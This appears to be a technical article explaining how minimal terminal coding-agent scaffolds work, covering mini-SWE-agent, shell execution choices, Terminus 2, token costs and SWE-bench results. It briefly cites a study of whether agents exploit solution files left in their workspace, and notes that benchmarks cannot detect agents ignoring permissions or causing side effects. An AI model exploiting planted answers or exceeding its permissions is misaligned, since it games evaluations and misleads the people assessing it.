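# Minimal scaffolds for coding agents that work in a terminal

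## How a language model works through a terminal

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and change files, run programs, and use the results to decide what to do next. Many coding agents do most of this through a terminal, a text window where a person types commands and reads the output. The survey *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a terminal agent if it makes progress mainly by running commands, their output shapes what it does next, and the work would change materially without the terminal. This definition excludes a program that writes one patch and never runs it, as well as a chat assistant that is merely started from a command line.

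A terminal passes text to and from a shell, a program that reads each line as a command and runs it. On Linux, the shell is most often bash. The command `ls src` lists the files in the folder `src`, `python test.py` runs a program, and `sed` can rewrite a line inside a file, so one interface is enough to inspect, edit and test code. A command prints ordinary output on one channel and error messages on another. It also returns an exit code, a whole number that is by convention 0 for success and anything else for failure. Programs follow this convention loosely. For example, the search program `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, which may be the result the user wanted. Commands can also have lasting effects, such as deleting a file that later commands need.

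For this reason, people who leave an agent unattended usually run it in a container, most often with Docker. A container has its own files, processes and installed programs but shares the core of the host machine's operating system. Containers created from the same recipe file start in the same state, and the operator can delete them after the run.

A model's input and output are also text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model keeps no memory of a run between calls, so each call must include any information about earlier steps that the model will use. The context window is the maximum number of tokens that fit in one call. It reaches a million for some of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, according to *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents.

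### One step of the loop

Suppose the task is to repair a program whose date test fails. One step might run as follows.

```
reason    The failing test calls parse_date. Find its definition.
act       grep -rn "def parse_date" src/
observe   src/dates.py:41:def parse_date(text):    (exit code 0)
```

The model wrote the first two lines. It can't run anything itself, so the surrounding software extracts the command from the model's text, passes it to the shell, waits for it to finish, and adds the output and exit code to the record. The software then calls the model again with the whole record. The model's next command might print the lines around line 41. The loop stops when the model signals that it has finished or when the loop reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

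This pattern is called ReAct, from "reasoning" and "acting". Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, credits it to a 2023 paper by Yao and colleagues. He read the code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven use a plain sequential ReAct loop as their main control structure. Most of the agents add something to their basic structure, such as a cycle that runs the tests and sends failures back, a separate planning stage, or fresh attempts after a failure. Only two come close to having a single structure. One of them is mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small research scaffold that uses only ReAct.

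Because the software sends the record again at every step, the total input grows much faster than the record itself. If the opening prompt has *p* tokens and each step adds *k*, the input over *n* steps totals *np* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens, 1,000 new tokens a step and 50 steps, the last call contains 51,000 tokens and the whole run 1,325,000. Many model providers reduce the cost by caching, which lets them skip reprocessing the beginning of a call when it matches the previous call. Editing the early part of the record removes this saving, so shortening the history can raise or lower the total cost.

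### The scaffold, and four choices in its design

The scaffold is the software that sends the model its prompts, carries out its actions and returns the results. Much of the recent literature uses "harness" instead, and Barbaste and colleagues treat the two words as near-synonyms, though "harness" tends to mean the finished product. An evaluation harness, by contrast, wraps a whole agent to run it on test tasks.

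The same model can run in many scaffolds, and most open-source scaffolds accept many models. An agent's performance depends on both the scaffold and the model. Rombaut points to an earlier comparison of two agents' recorded runs, in which OpenHands ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Prometheus on DeepSeek-V3. Because both the scaffold and the model differed, such data can't show which one caused a difference in behaviour.

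A scaffold's developer has to decide which actions to offer, how to execute commands, what history the model sees, and who may stop or approve an action. These choices correspond fairly closely to the four layers in the survey by Bin and colleagues: interface and observation; runtime and workspace; harness and context; and control, verification, recovery and governance. Rombaut's taxonomy is more detailed, with twelve dimensions in three groups covering control of the loop, tools and the environment, and the management of context, stored state and models. He discusses approval under the isolation of commands, not as a separate dimension.

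*Actions.* The agents Rombaut examined have between zero and 37 tools, but their abilities differ less than those counts suggest. Every agent that lets the model steer its own work can read, search, edit and execute, and mini-SWE-agent does all four through bash. Additional tools mostly split these abilities into named operations with fixed arguments. Anthropic still instructs the model in Claude Code to prefer a dedicated tool to the shell where one exists, explaining that this can make the work easier for the user to follow and review.

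A scaffold can keep one shell open for the whole run or start a new one for each command. If each command gets a new shell, `cd src` doesn't affect the next command, so the model must combine the two on one line, as in `cd src && ls`. An open shell keeps the current folder and any variables, even if they were set by mistake. Changes to files last in both cases. The shell can run directly on the user's machine, under restrictions enforced by the operating system, or in a container.

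The simplest scaffold sends the model the entire history until it overflows the context window, at which point mini-SWE-agent crashes. Others drop old command output or have a model replace the older steps with a summary. Seven of the eleven systems in the study by Barbaste and colleagues summarise once the history passes a threshold. A summary can omit a file name the model needs, and Rombaut found that Google's Gemini CLI makes an extra model call to check for such losses.

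A person, a written rule, a numerical limit or a second model can determine whether an agent's action is approved and when the agent stops. According to Rombaut's reading of OpenAI's Codex CLI, a separate model scores the risk of each proposed action from 0 to 100, and the scaffold blocks any action that scores above 80. OpenCode, an open-source agent, asks the user what to do after three identical tool calls in a row. Pi, another open-source agent, has no cap on turns and no detector for repetition, and its documentation gives reasons for both omissions.

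The table places seven products on the four choices, using the two source-code studies.

| Product | Actions offered | How commands run | History the model sees | Who may stop or approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Bash only | New shell for each command, locally or in a container | Everything, unshortened | Limits on steps, cost and time |
| Aider | None for the model to call; it writes edits as text | On the user's machine | Summary of older conversation | The user, who picks the files and supervises |
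| OpenHands | Shell, file editor, browser and others | In a container or remote workspace | Summary of older steps; full log kept on disk | Container boundary; detector for repeated steps |
| Claude Code | 43 tools, including a shell | On the user's machine, with an optional sandbox | Summary near the limit | Permission checks on each tool; the user |
| Codex CLI | About 25 to 30 tools | In an operating-system sandbox | Summary at a token limit | Written rules; a second model |
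| Gemini CLI | 35 or more tools | In an operating-system sandbox or a container | Summary past half the limit; latest 30% word for word | Rules that allow, block or ask the user |
| OpenCode | 17 tools | On the user's machine, no sandbox | Old output dropped, then a summary | Written rules; the user |

Some of these cells are less certain than they look. Barbaste and colleagues studied Claude Code from a snapshot of its source that had circulated since March 2026. Anthropic did not publish that snapshot as documentation, and the current product may differ. The two studies disagree about Gemini CLI. Rombaut, writing in April 2026, lists it as running commands in the local shell without isolation, while Barbaste and colleagues describe sandboxing on three operating systems in the July release. The code may have changed in between, or Rombaut may have recorded what happens when the user leaves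 the sandbox off. Google has also ended the Gemini CLI service for consumers and replaced it with Antigravity CLI, which is closed-source.

### What two benchmarks ask of an agent

Most claims about scaffolds rest on benchmarks, and two benchmarks come up constantly. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues (reports of faults or missing features) from Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to SWE-bench, human annotators checked that each description is clear, the tests are correct and the task is solvable. The agent receives the issue and the project's code from before the real repair, and has to change the code without seeing the tests used to grade it. The evaluator then runs tests that failed before the real repair and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. An issue counts as resolved only if all these tests pass, and the score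 is the share of issues resolved. Rombaut distrusts this score because some issue descriptions give away the solution.

The full leaderboard on the SWE-bench website mixes systems of every design. A "bash only" view shows results for models that were all run in mini-SWE-agent, so the scaffold stays roughly constant while the model varies. However, version 1 of mini-SWE-agent extracted the command from the model's free text, while version 2 has the model issue it as a structured call. According to SWE-bench, results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

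Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work, such as installing software, configuring a system or processing data. Versions 2.0 and 2.1 each have 89 expert-written tasks. Each task comes with an instruction, a container and tests that check the state of the container after the agent has finished. One task asks the agent to install a software package called magsac. Bin and colleagues describe a run in which mini-SWE-agent, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, repeatedly tried to build the package and stopped without checking that it would load. The run scored zero because the tests could not find the package when they tried to load it.

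*TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes three checks on the fairness of the tests in its benchmark, which was built from recordings of people working in terminals. A reference solution must pass every test, running nothing must fail every test, and each truncated version of the solution must fail at least one. The tests judge only the final state, so agents can reach it by a different route from the human's. In the median case, the agent's set of commands overlapped with the human's by only 21.4 per cent.

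The same freedom is a drawback for anyone who cares how the work was done. Bin and colleagues reviewed what benchmarks make visible and found that neither SWE-bench nor Terminal-Bench offers a basis for judging whether an agent respected permissions and avoided side effects. A run that deletes something irrelevant to the tests can score the same as a careful one. The task count behind a Terminal-Bench score also needs checking, because published counts differ. Bin and colleagues report 241 tasks for version 2.1, and Chu and colleagues count 241 unique Terminal-Bench tasks, but the current versions have 89.

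### How much the scaffold should do

In Agentless, a research system, the scaffold fixes the whole procedure. Ten scripts run in sequence to find the faulty code, generate candidate patches and choose among them, and the model never issues a command. Mini-SWE-agent, at the opposite extreme, lets the model issue shell commands in a loop. Both have achieved respectable results at repairing code in repositories.

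In the cleanest comparison in the survey, Bin and colleagues ran three scaffolds on the same tasks with the same two models, the smaller and larger versions of DeepSeek-V4. The scaffolds were mini-SWE-agent, OpenHands and SWE-agent, which offers commands made for the model. With the smaller version, mini-SWE-agent resolved 55.7 per cent of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, SWE-agent 58.7 and OpenHands 51.7. On the 80 tasks of Claw-SWE-Bench Lite, which spans several programming languages, mini-SWE-agent resolved 58.8 per cent, SWE-agent 76.3 and OpenHands 68.8. Switching to the larger version changed no scaffold's score by more than 2.5 percentage points.

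The bash-only scaffold was three points behind SWE-agent on one set, which was not a significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. On the other set it was more than 17 points behind, and that difference remained significant. This is a reason not to assume that the scaffold has stopped mattering, but it does not show that the special commands made the difference. The three systems also differ in their prompts and in how they manage context, and each task had only one run per condition.

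Chu and colleagues, however, tested eight leading models and six agents on 200 terminal tasks and found that the scaffold mainly affected the cost of reaching a given level of success, with little effect on the highest level achievable. Their models and tasks were different, so the two findings can both be true. Barbaste and colleagues add that most of the code in commercial scaffolds serves safety, recovery, extension and user convenience, which benchmark scores barely measure.

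A shell lets the model do nearly everything a computer can do, but according to the survey, it also produces noisier records and changes that are harder to undo. Predefined operations make runs more orderly but may prevent the model from using an approach it would otherwise have found. The case for each addition to a working bash loop therefore depends on how badly the model does that job with the shell alone, and on whether the addition makes the run easier for a person to check.

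## Writing the smallest loop and running its commands

A loop that gives a model only bash fits in about twenty lines. The best-known version is mini-SWE-agent, which researchers from Princeton and Stanford released in 2025, a year after SWE-agent, their scaffold with commands designed for the model. On the project page, *Mini SWE Agent*, they ask whether an agent a hundred times simpler could work nearly as well. In the tutorial *Building a minimal AI agent from scratch*, four of the developers, including Lieret and Jimenez, build the same design in about 60 lines of Python.

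The "100 lines" the project advertises cover only the class that contains the loop. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, puts the code at about 9,000 lines of Python. The package also has connectors for model providers and containers, a batch runner and a trajectory viewer.

### The loop and its parts

In pseudocode, the loop looks like this:

```
messages = [system_prompt, task_prompt(task, os_name)]
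steps, cost = 0, 0
while True:
    if steps >= MAX_STEPS or cost >= MAX_COST:
        return "limit reached"
    reply, price = call_model(messages)
    steps, cost = steps + 1, cost + price
    messages.append(reply)
    commands = find_commands(reply)
    if len(commands) != 1:
        messages.append("Give exactly one command, in this form: ...")
        continue
    try:
        output, code = run_in_new_shell(commands[0], timeout=30)
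    except TimeoutExpired:
        messages.append("Timed out after 30 seconds.")
        continue
    if output.startswith(FINISH_PHRASE):
        return "submitted", output
    messages.append(f"exit code {code}\n" + clip(output, 10_000))
```

The list of messages starts with a system prompt and a task prompt. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) reproduces both from version 1. The system prompt requires some reasoning and then exactly one command in a marked block. The task prompt contains the issue, the name of the operating system, and sample commands for creating, viewing and editing files. It also suggests an order of work, which is to read the relevant files, write a script that reproduces the fault, edit the code, run the script again, try edge cases and submit. On a Mac, the prompt includes a warning that `sed -i` needs an extra empty argument. So the model still has to learn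 an interface in a bash-only scaffold, and the prompts describe it in prose.

Researchers adapt these texts to their own tasks. *You don't need long context* (2026) removes the instructions specific to software repair to make the agent general-purpose. The resulting system prompt instructs the model to inspect the evidence, act, observe the result, verify it against the task, and keep command output focused.

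A single regular expression can extract the command by matching the text between the block's two markers. Weaker models sometimes leave out the markers or write two blocks. Lieret and colleagues respond to either mistake with an error message that repeats the required format, and the loop continues. A model that never gets the format right could use up its whole budget this way, so the setup in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) stops the agent after three malformed replies in a row.

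*Execution.* The function `run_in_new_shell` calls `subprocess.run`, a Python function that starts a program, waits for it to end and returns its output. Lieret and colleagues merge error messages into the ordinary output and stop any command still running after 30 seconds. Without the time limit, a command that opened the text editor vim would run forever, because nobody is there to press a key. The tutorial also sets environment variables that turn off progress bars and make programs print long text all at once instead of a screen at a time.

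The tutorial's more specific error handling mistakenly catches Python's `TimeoutError`, but `subprocess.run` raises `TimeoutExpired`, which is a separate exception. If a builder copied that part unchanged, a command that timed out would end the whole run.

Truncating command output prevents a single build log from adding tens of thousands of tokens that the model would read again at every later step. A sensible rule is to keep the beginning and end of the output, because programs tend to print the fatal error last. If the loop also reports how many characters it removed, the model can rerun the command with a narrower filter. The 10,000-character limit in the pseudocode is only an example.

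*Finish signal.* To finish, the model runs `echo COMPLETE_TASK_AND_SUBMIT_FINAL_OUTPUT`. According to Gulati, the scaffold checks for this phrase at the start of the command's output, not in the command itself. The agent can therefore put its result after the phrase. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit whose loop mirrors mini-SWE-agent's configuration for SWE-bench, collects the finished patch this way. The run would also end if the model printed a file that happened to begin with the phrase.

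The loop checks its step and cost limits before each model call, so a run can exceed its cost limit by the price of one call. The right limits depend on the task. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) allows 75 steps for fixing a reported bug. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* allows 120 commands, five dollars and 40 minutes, and limits each command to two minutes. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) allows 1,000 steps and six hours because its tasks require the agent to rebuild a whole program from the program's documentation and a copy that the agent can run but not read.

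A model can't plan around a limit it isn't shown. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, agents tended to use their whole budget exploring and submit nothing. The researchers' only change to the standard format for results was to add the number of commands used so far.

### A bug fix in five commands

For the failing date test from the earlier example, a complete run might look like this.

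| Step | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `python test.py` | `AssertionError: 2025-03-04 != 2025-04-03`, exit code 1 |
| 2 | `grep -rn "def parse_date" src/` | `src/dates.py:41:def parse_date(text):`, exit code 0 |
| 3 | `sed -n '41,43p' src/dates.py` | Line 42 reads the date with the pattern `"%m/%d/%Y"`, exit code 0 |
| 4 | `sed -i '42s#%m/%d#%d/%m#' src/dates.py && python test.py` | `OK`, exit code 0 |
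| 5 | `echo COMPLETE_TASK_AND_SUBMIT_FINAL_OUTPUT` | The run ends |

The program read the month before the day, and step 4 swaps them. The `&&` runs the test only if `sed` exits with 0. But `sed` also exits with 0 when its pattern matches nothing, so only the test shows that the edit worked.

The scaffold passes all five commands to bash as strings. The loop doesn't distinguish an edit from a search, which keeps the code short but leaves no obvious place to add a rule that applies only to edits.

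Real runs on small tasks can be just as short. Gulati recorded a run where the model had to test the Collatz conjecture, a claim about a simple number sequence, and find the starting number up to one million with the longest sequence. The model used four commands. It listed the folder, searched it for existing code, wrote and ran a script with one command, and submitted.

### How the current version reads a command

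The pseudocode reads text blocks, as version 1 did. Version 2 normally uses structured tool calls, which the provider's API returns separately from the text. Bash is still the only tool.

The developers' descriptions of mini-SWE-agent reflect the change. *The 100 line AI agent that solves GitHub issues & more*, the introduction to version 1, says the agent doesn't use the tool-calling interface at all. The page for version 2 says only that it doesn't need to. EvalScope's imitation of the loop uses tool calls by default, but the format is configurable.

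Text blocks work with any model that can follow a format, including small open models that handle tool calls badly. With tool calls, the builder doesn't have to write a parser, but the code depends more on the provider. Lieret and colleagues expect no difference in performance, though they give no measurements.

The number of commands allowed per step has also changed. Version 1 rejected any reply that didn't contain exactly one command. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, from July 2026, describes each step of mini-SWE-agent as one or more commands with one output for each. To support this, a builder would replace the length check in the pseudocode with an inner loop over the commands. Runs then need fewer model calls, but the model writes the second command before seeing the first one's output.

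### A new process for every command

mini-SWE-agent runs each command in its own shell, which exits when the command ends. Most earlier agents kept one shell open for the whole run, and mini-SWE-agent's *FAQ* gives three reasons against that. First, it's hard to tell when a command in an open shell has finished. The developers tried several methods, including watching process numbers and waiting for the shell's prompt to return, and found all of them unreliable. Second, a bad command can kill the shell. Third, interrupting a command can leave the shell in a state that garbles later output. With a separate process for each command, the operating system reports when the command ends, along with its exit code, and a crash affects nothing else.

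This choice simplifies three other jobs.

*Moving into a container.* The builder replaces `subprocess.run` with `docker exec`, which runs a command inside a container that is already running. The container needs only bash. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) gives an idea of how well mini-SWE-agent separates its parts. Making the agent use a different shell meant changing only the file that executes local commands, while adding reminders that depend on the task's wording meant changing the loop and the prompt template.

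Other sandboxes can need more upkeep. Nebius, a cloud company, warns that the mini-SWE-agent 2.4.6 adapter for its ConTree sandbox can't run with the current API. The design limits such a break to one component, but someone still has to fix it.

Between steps, a run consists of a list of messages and a container, so the scaffold has no open session to keep alive or restore after a dropped connection. For someone running 500 benchmark tasks in parallel, this probably matters more than the shorter code.

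Because no command depends on a hidden shell variable, replaying the same list of commands in a fresh copy of the container should produce the same files. This holds only if the commands don't depend on the time, the network, randomness, or exactly when a background process finished.

However, the agent must repeat its `cd` and variable settings in every command that needs them. Python projects often keep their libraries in a virtual environment, which a user normally activates once per shell. The agent must either activate it every time or call that environment's copy of Python by its full path. According to the FAQ, some models, including Claude, add the `cd` without being told to. Lieret and colleagues suggest that full paths and less hidden state might even help the model. This is plausible, since a model fifty steps into a run may get its current folder wrong, but they don't report testing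 it.

Losing interactive programs is a bigger problem. A debugger that waits for the next instruction, or an installer that prompts for an answer halfway through, can't work in a process that receives all its input at the start. The model can often avoid the problem by using an option such as `-y`, which answers yes to every prompt, or by writing the debugger's instructions in advance, though a debugger is much less useful that way.

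The developers argue in the FAQ that none of these limitations is a problem in practice, citing the agent's high SWE-bench scores. The scores are good evidence of this for repairing Python libraries, where a task rarely requires interacting with a running program, but they provide little evidence about system administration.

Scaffolds other than mini-SWE-agent also commonly start a new shell for each command. *SWE-OPD* (2026) trains and tests models in a scaffold with a file editor, a finish command and a bash tool that starts a new shell at each call. Lieret and colleagues describe Claude Code as a compromise that keeps the current folder between commands but not the variables. A scaffold can do the same by recording each shell's folder when it exits and starting the next shell there.

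### Keeping a shell open

Anthropic also offers developers a ready-made bash tool, which provides a persistent session, according to a tutorial by mathspp. The scaffold starts one shell and writes each command into it. To detect when a command has ended, scaffolds commonly append a second command that prints a random phrase and the exit code, then read the output until the phrase appears. This works for ordinary commands but fails if the command never ends. It also fails if the model forgets a closing quotation mark, because the shell then reads the second command as part of the unfinished quoted text.

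Not all sandbox vendors prefer fresh shells. *Shell Sessions*, the documentation for isorun's sandbox, recommends single commands for isolation and a persistent shell for running many commands in sequence or for low-latency work such as agent loops. For a local agent, latency is the weaker reason to keep a shell open, since starting one takes milliseconds and a model call usually takes seconds. It matters more when each new process requires a round trip to a remote sandbox.

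### Terminus 2 and the tmux session

Terminus 2, the reference agent that comes with Terminal-Bench, gives the model a whole terminal through tmux, a program that keeps a terminal session running in the background while other software sends keystrokes to it and reads the screen. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the agent's prompt. The model has to reply in JSON, a text format for structured data, with an analysis of the current screen, a plan, a list of commands and, optionally, a flag that marks the task as complete.

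Each command has two fields. One contains the exact keystrokes, including the newline that stands for the Enter key, or a code such as `C-c` for Ctrl+C. The other sets how many seconds to wait before the next command, with a default of one. The prompt recommends 0.1 seconds for commands like `cd`, one second for compiling a file and longer for slow jobs, but never more than 60. It tells the model to prefer short waits, because the model can always send empty keystrokes and check the terminal again.

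The model now has to judge from the screen whether a command has finished, the difficulty that made mini-SWE-agent's developers give up the persistent shell. In return, it can operate debuggers, editors and installers, and interrupt a program it started by mistake. A short wait can require an extra model call, and the exit code appears only if the model sends a command to print it. Quotation marks and line breaks must also be escaped in JSON, which makes writing a long file through keystrokes more error-prone than writing it in a plain text block.

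### One server under three designs

Suppose the task is to serve the folder `site` on port 8000, check that the page loads, and stop the server. With a new process for each command, the model could take three steps, one per line:

```
python3 -m http.server 8000 --directory site > /tmp/server.log 2>&1 & echo $! > /tmp/server.pid
sleep 1; curl -s localhost:8000
kill $(cat /tmp/server.pid)
```

The single `&` runs the server in the background, where it keeps running after its shell exits. The server's output must go to a file, because `subprocess.run` would otherwise keep waiting for text that the server might still print. The shell stores the server's process ID in the variable `$!`, which disappears when the shell exits, so the command saves the ID to a file.

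If the model forgets the `&`, it gets a timeout message after 30 seconds. Python then kills the shell it started but not necessarily the server the shell started, so a second attempt may fail because the port is still in use. The latest output doesn't show the cause of that error.

In a persistent shell, the same job is closer to what a person would type:

```
cd site
python3 -m http.server 8000 &
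curl -s localhost:8000
kill $!
```

The folder and the process number carry over from line to line, but the server logs each request to the same terminal, so the output of `curl` arrives mixed with the log. Without the `&`, the server blocks the shell, so the phrase that marks the end never appears and the scaffold has to interrupt the server or start a new shell.

In Terminus 2, one reply can contain several of these steps:

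```
{
  "analysis": "The terminal shows an empty prompt in /app.",
  "plan": "Start the server in the background and request the page.",
  "commands": [
    {"keystrokes": "cd site\n", "duration": 0.1},
    {"keystrokes": "python3 -m http.server 8000 &\n", "duration": 1.0},
    {"keystrokes": "curl -s localhost:8000\n", "duration": 0.5}
  ],
  "task_complete": false
}
```

Here the model can easily recover from forgetting the `&`. The next screen shows the server's start-up message and no prompt, so the model can send `C-c` and rerun the command with `&`. If a benchmark tests whether the server is running after the agent has finished, all three versions would have to leave out the last step.

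If the model knows shell conventions well, running each command in a new process is enough for this task and gives the cleanest results. The model has to write its commands more carefully than with Terminus 2, but it doesn't have to read the screen as carefully.

Published scores for Terminus 2 don't show which design is better. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) ran it unmodified with GPT-5.5, which solved 21 of 36 tasks drawn from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Pi and colleagues measured 52.4 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 on SWE-bench Verified tasks they had converted to Terminal-Bench's format.

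Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Terminus 2 with the companies' own scaffolds on a different set of software tasks. The effect of Terminus 2's raw terminal varied by model. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5 per cent in Terminus 2 and 54.7 per cent in OpenAI's Codex CLI, while GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest version, scored 37.4 and 52.1 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7 per cent in Terminus 2, higher than the 53.4 per cent that Anthropic reported.

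Two loops can also produce very different scores when both offer only a shell. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, a study of whether agents use solution files left in their workspace, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on bash-only trajectories and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. It scored 46.9 per cent in the first version of Terminus and 25.2 per cent in SWE-agent, which had bash and a submit command. They had converted both scaffolds to tool calls, so the gap must come from something else, such as the prompts or the handling of history. A single fine-tuned model may be unusually sensitive to such details. Still, "bash only" describes the actions a scaffold offers and leaves most of the loop unspecified.

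### What a growing history costs

Mini-SWE-agent never shortens its history, so its total input follows the formula given earlier, *np* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens, 1,000 new tokens a step and 40 steps, the prompt accounts for 80,000 tokens and the repeated history for 780,000. The model reads 860,000 tokens in a run that produces about 40,000 new ones. The last 12 calls account for about half of the total. A run of 20 steps would need 230,000 tokens, so doubling the steps nearly quadruples the total input.

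Truncation matters for the same reason. If the command in step 5 prints 10,000 unnecessary tokens, the model rereads them in each of the 35 remaining calls, which adds 350,000 tokens.

Prompt caching lowers the price of text that the provider has already processed in an earlier call. The last call contains 41,000 tokens, and each is charged at the full rate once. The other 819,000 tokens sent during the run are repeats. If the provider charges a fraction *r* of the normal rate for repeats, the whole run costs as much as 41,000 + 819,000*r* tokens at the normal rate. When *r* is one tenth, that comes to 122,900 tokens, about a seventh of the uncached cost. Actual prices differ between providers, and some also charge extra for storing text in the cache.

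An append-only history keeps this saving, but small design decisions can undo it. For example, a command counter at the top of the system prompt would change the beginning of every call and make the cache useless. Putting the counter at the end of each new result avoids this because the earlier text stays the same.

Caching lowers the cost of the repeated input, but that cost still grows with the square of the number of steps. Caching also doesn't free any space in the context window, because the whole last call must fit, cached or not. Shortening the history addresses both problems but can remove information the model needs.

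Yang and colleagues ran mini-SWE-agent on ProgramBench's rebuilding tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 calls and $27.09 per task, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 93 calls and $3.81, and GPT 5.4 averaged 16 calls and $0.33. If each step added 1,000 tokens to the history, a run of 475 calls would read about 113 million tokens, with 476,000 in the last call alone. Despite its longer runs, Sonnet 4.6 passed at least 95 per cent of the tests on only 1.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 3.0 per cent for Opus 4.7. No model completed a task in full. A builder who sees costs rise should therefore check the number of steps first.

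### Scores with nothing but bash

The earliest score for mini-SWE-agent, 65 per cent on SWE-bench with Claude Sonnet 4 in the summer of 2025, appears in *mini-swe-agent*, an entry in SourcePulse's catalogue of software projects. The developers later claimed more than 74 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro. Lieret and colleagues give the best result as 74 per cent, which they describe as only a few per cent below highly optimised agents. Most of the rise presumably comes from the models, since the loop stayed almost the same.

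SWE-bench now shows the bash-only leaderboard by default for SWE-bench Verified and marks the runs that its own team performed or checked. Willison welcomed the February 2026 update because model developers usually report such scores themselves. The bash-only view uses the 500 tasks of the Verified set, not the 2,294 he cites, which is the size of the full SWE-bench.

The most recent table comes from Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, a separate evaluation that also uses mini-SWE-agent for its leading entries. On 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 was first with 97.0 per cent, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2. Per task, Opus 5 used 1.09 million tokens, cost $1.29 and took just under ten minutes. The formula above gives about that many tokens for 45 steps.

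The first and third models are only four tasks apart out of 500, which is too few to rank them. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark. Older comparisons with companies' published scores are also weaker because not everyone ran the same tasks. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, and Epoch AI leaves out 16 that don't run reliably on its machines.

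For someone choosing a scaffold, the 97 per cent is more informative than the ranking, because it means a purpose-built interface could raise the strongest current models' score on this benchmark by at most three percentage points. Any larger benefit would have to come on other tasks, with weaker models, or in something the score doesn't measure, such as cost.

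## Adding commands made for the model

In early 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, solved only 33 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite when its only tool was a shell. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tried to raise that number without changing the model. They used the term "agent-computer interface" for the commands a scaffold offers and the format of its feedback.

Their argument starts with human programmers, who could do everything in a shell but work faster in an editor that marks mistakes and jumps between files. A model might also benefit from better software, but it would need a different kind. People skim past irrelevant output, while a model has to process every token, and irrelevant text can make its next decision worse.

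### Ten commands on top of the shell

SWE-agent left bash available and added ten commands.

*Search.* `find_file` looks for a file by name, `search_file` looks for a string in one file, and `search_dir` looks for a string in a directory. `search_dir` lists the matching files with the number of matches in each. If a search finds more than 50 results, the scaffold shows none and suggests a narrower query. This requires an extra model call, but it prevents a vague search from filling the context window, as a `grep` search can.

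`open` shows a 100-line window of a file, with line numbers, the file's path, its total length, and the number of lines above and below the window. `goto`, `scroll_down` and `scroll_up` move the window, so the model doesn't have to calculate each new range of lines, as it would with `sed`.

The `edit` command replaces a range of lines in the open file and displays the result. `create` makes a new file, and `submit` ends the run.

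SWE-agent's interface also shortens the history. It keeps the last five command outputs in full and replaces each older one with a line such as "Old output omitted (101 lines)", but keeps all of the model's own reasoning and commands. The aim was to save tokens and to remove outdated copies of files the model had since changed.

Each collapse changes the record several steps back, so part of the saving from caching is lost. In the earlier 40-step cost example, if 800 of each step's 1,000 new tokens are command output, collapsing old output cuts the total input from 860,000 tokens to about 390,000. But with cached text at a tenth of the normal price, the collapsed run costs as much as about 199,000 full-price tokens, compared with 122,900 for the untouched history.

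Yang and colleagues arrived at this design by reading the agent's runs on development tasks and by testing combinations of settings. They drew four principles from the work:

1. Actions should be simple, with few options and short documentation.
2. Actions should be compact, so that one step completes a whole operation.
3. Feedback should be informative but concise.
4. Guardrails should catch mistakes before they lead to more mistakes.

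The `edit` command follows all four. It takes three arguments, can replace any number of lines at once, shows the changed code, and rejects an edit that breaks the file.

### One edit, two ways

Suppose `parse_date`, the function repaired in the earlier example, must also accept dates written with dashes. With the file open in SWE-agent, the model would write:

```
edit 42:42
    text = text.replace("-", "/")
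    return datetime.strptime(text, "%d/%m/%Y")
end_of_edit
```

The scaffold replaces line 42 with the two new lines and shows the code around them with updated line numbers. With `sed` on Linux, the same change looks like this:

```
sed -i '42s|.*|    text = text.replace("-", "/")\n    return datetime.strptime(text, "%d/%m/%Y")|' src/dates.py
```

The pattern `.*` matches all of line 42, and `\n` starts a new line in the replacement. The model has to choose a separator that doesn't occur in the code, which rules out the usual `/` here. It also has to escape any single quotation marks in the code, because single quotation marks enclose the whole instruction. If the command succeeds, it prints nothing.

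Yang and colleagues claim that an edit of several lines takes several `sed` calls. The command above does it in one, but it is easy to get wrong, and GPT-4 Turbo often struggled with details such as indentation. A model that writes bash well would add `&& sed -n '40,45p' src/dates.py` to see the result in the same step. Except for the syntax check, the advantages of `edit` over `sed` therefore depend on how well the model uses the shell.

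### The syntax check

The check works roughly as follows:

```
def edit(path, first, last, new_text):
    before = read(path)
    write(path, replace_lines(before, first, last, new_text))
    attempt = view(path, first)
    errors = run_linter(path)
    if errors:
        write(path, before)
        return errors + attempt + view(path, first)
    return attempt
```

A linter is a program that looks for mistakes in code without running it. SWE-agent uses flake8, a linter for Python, with eight of its rules switched on. They cover broken syntax, bad indentation, files the linter can't read, duplicate argument names, and names that the code uses but never defines. Undefined names go beyond syntax, since Python will load a file that contains one and fail only when it runs that line.

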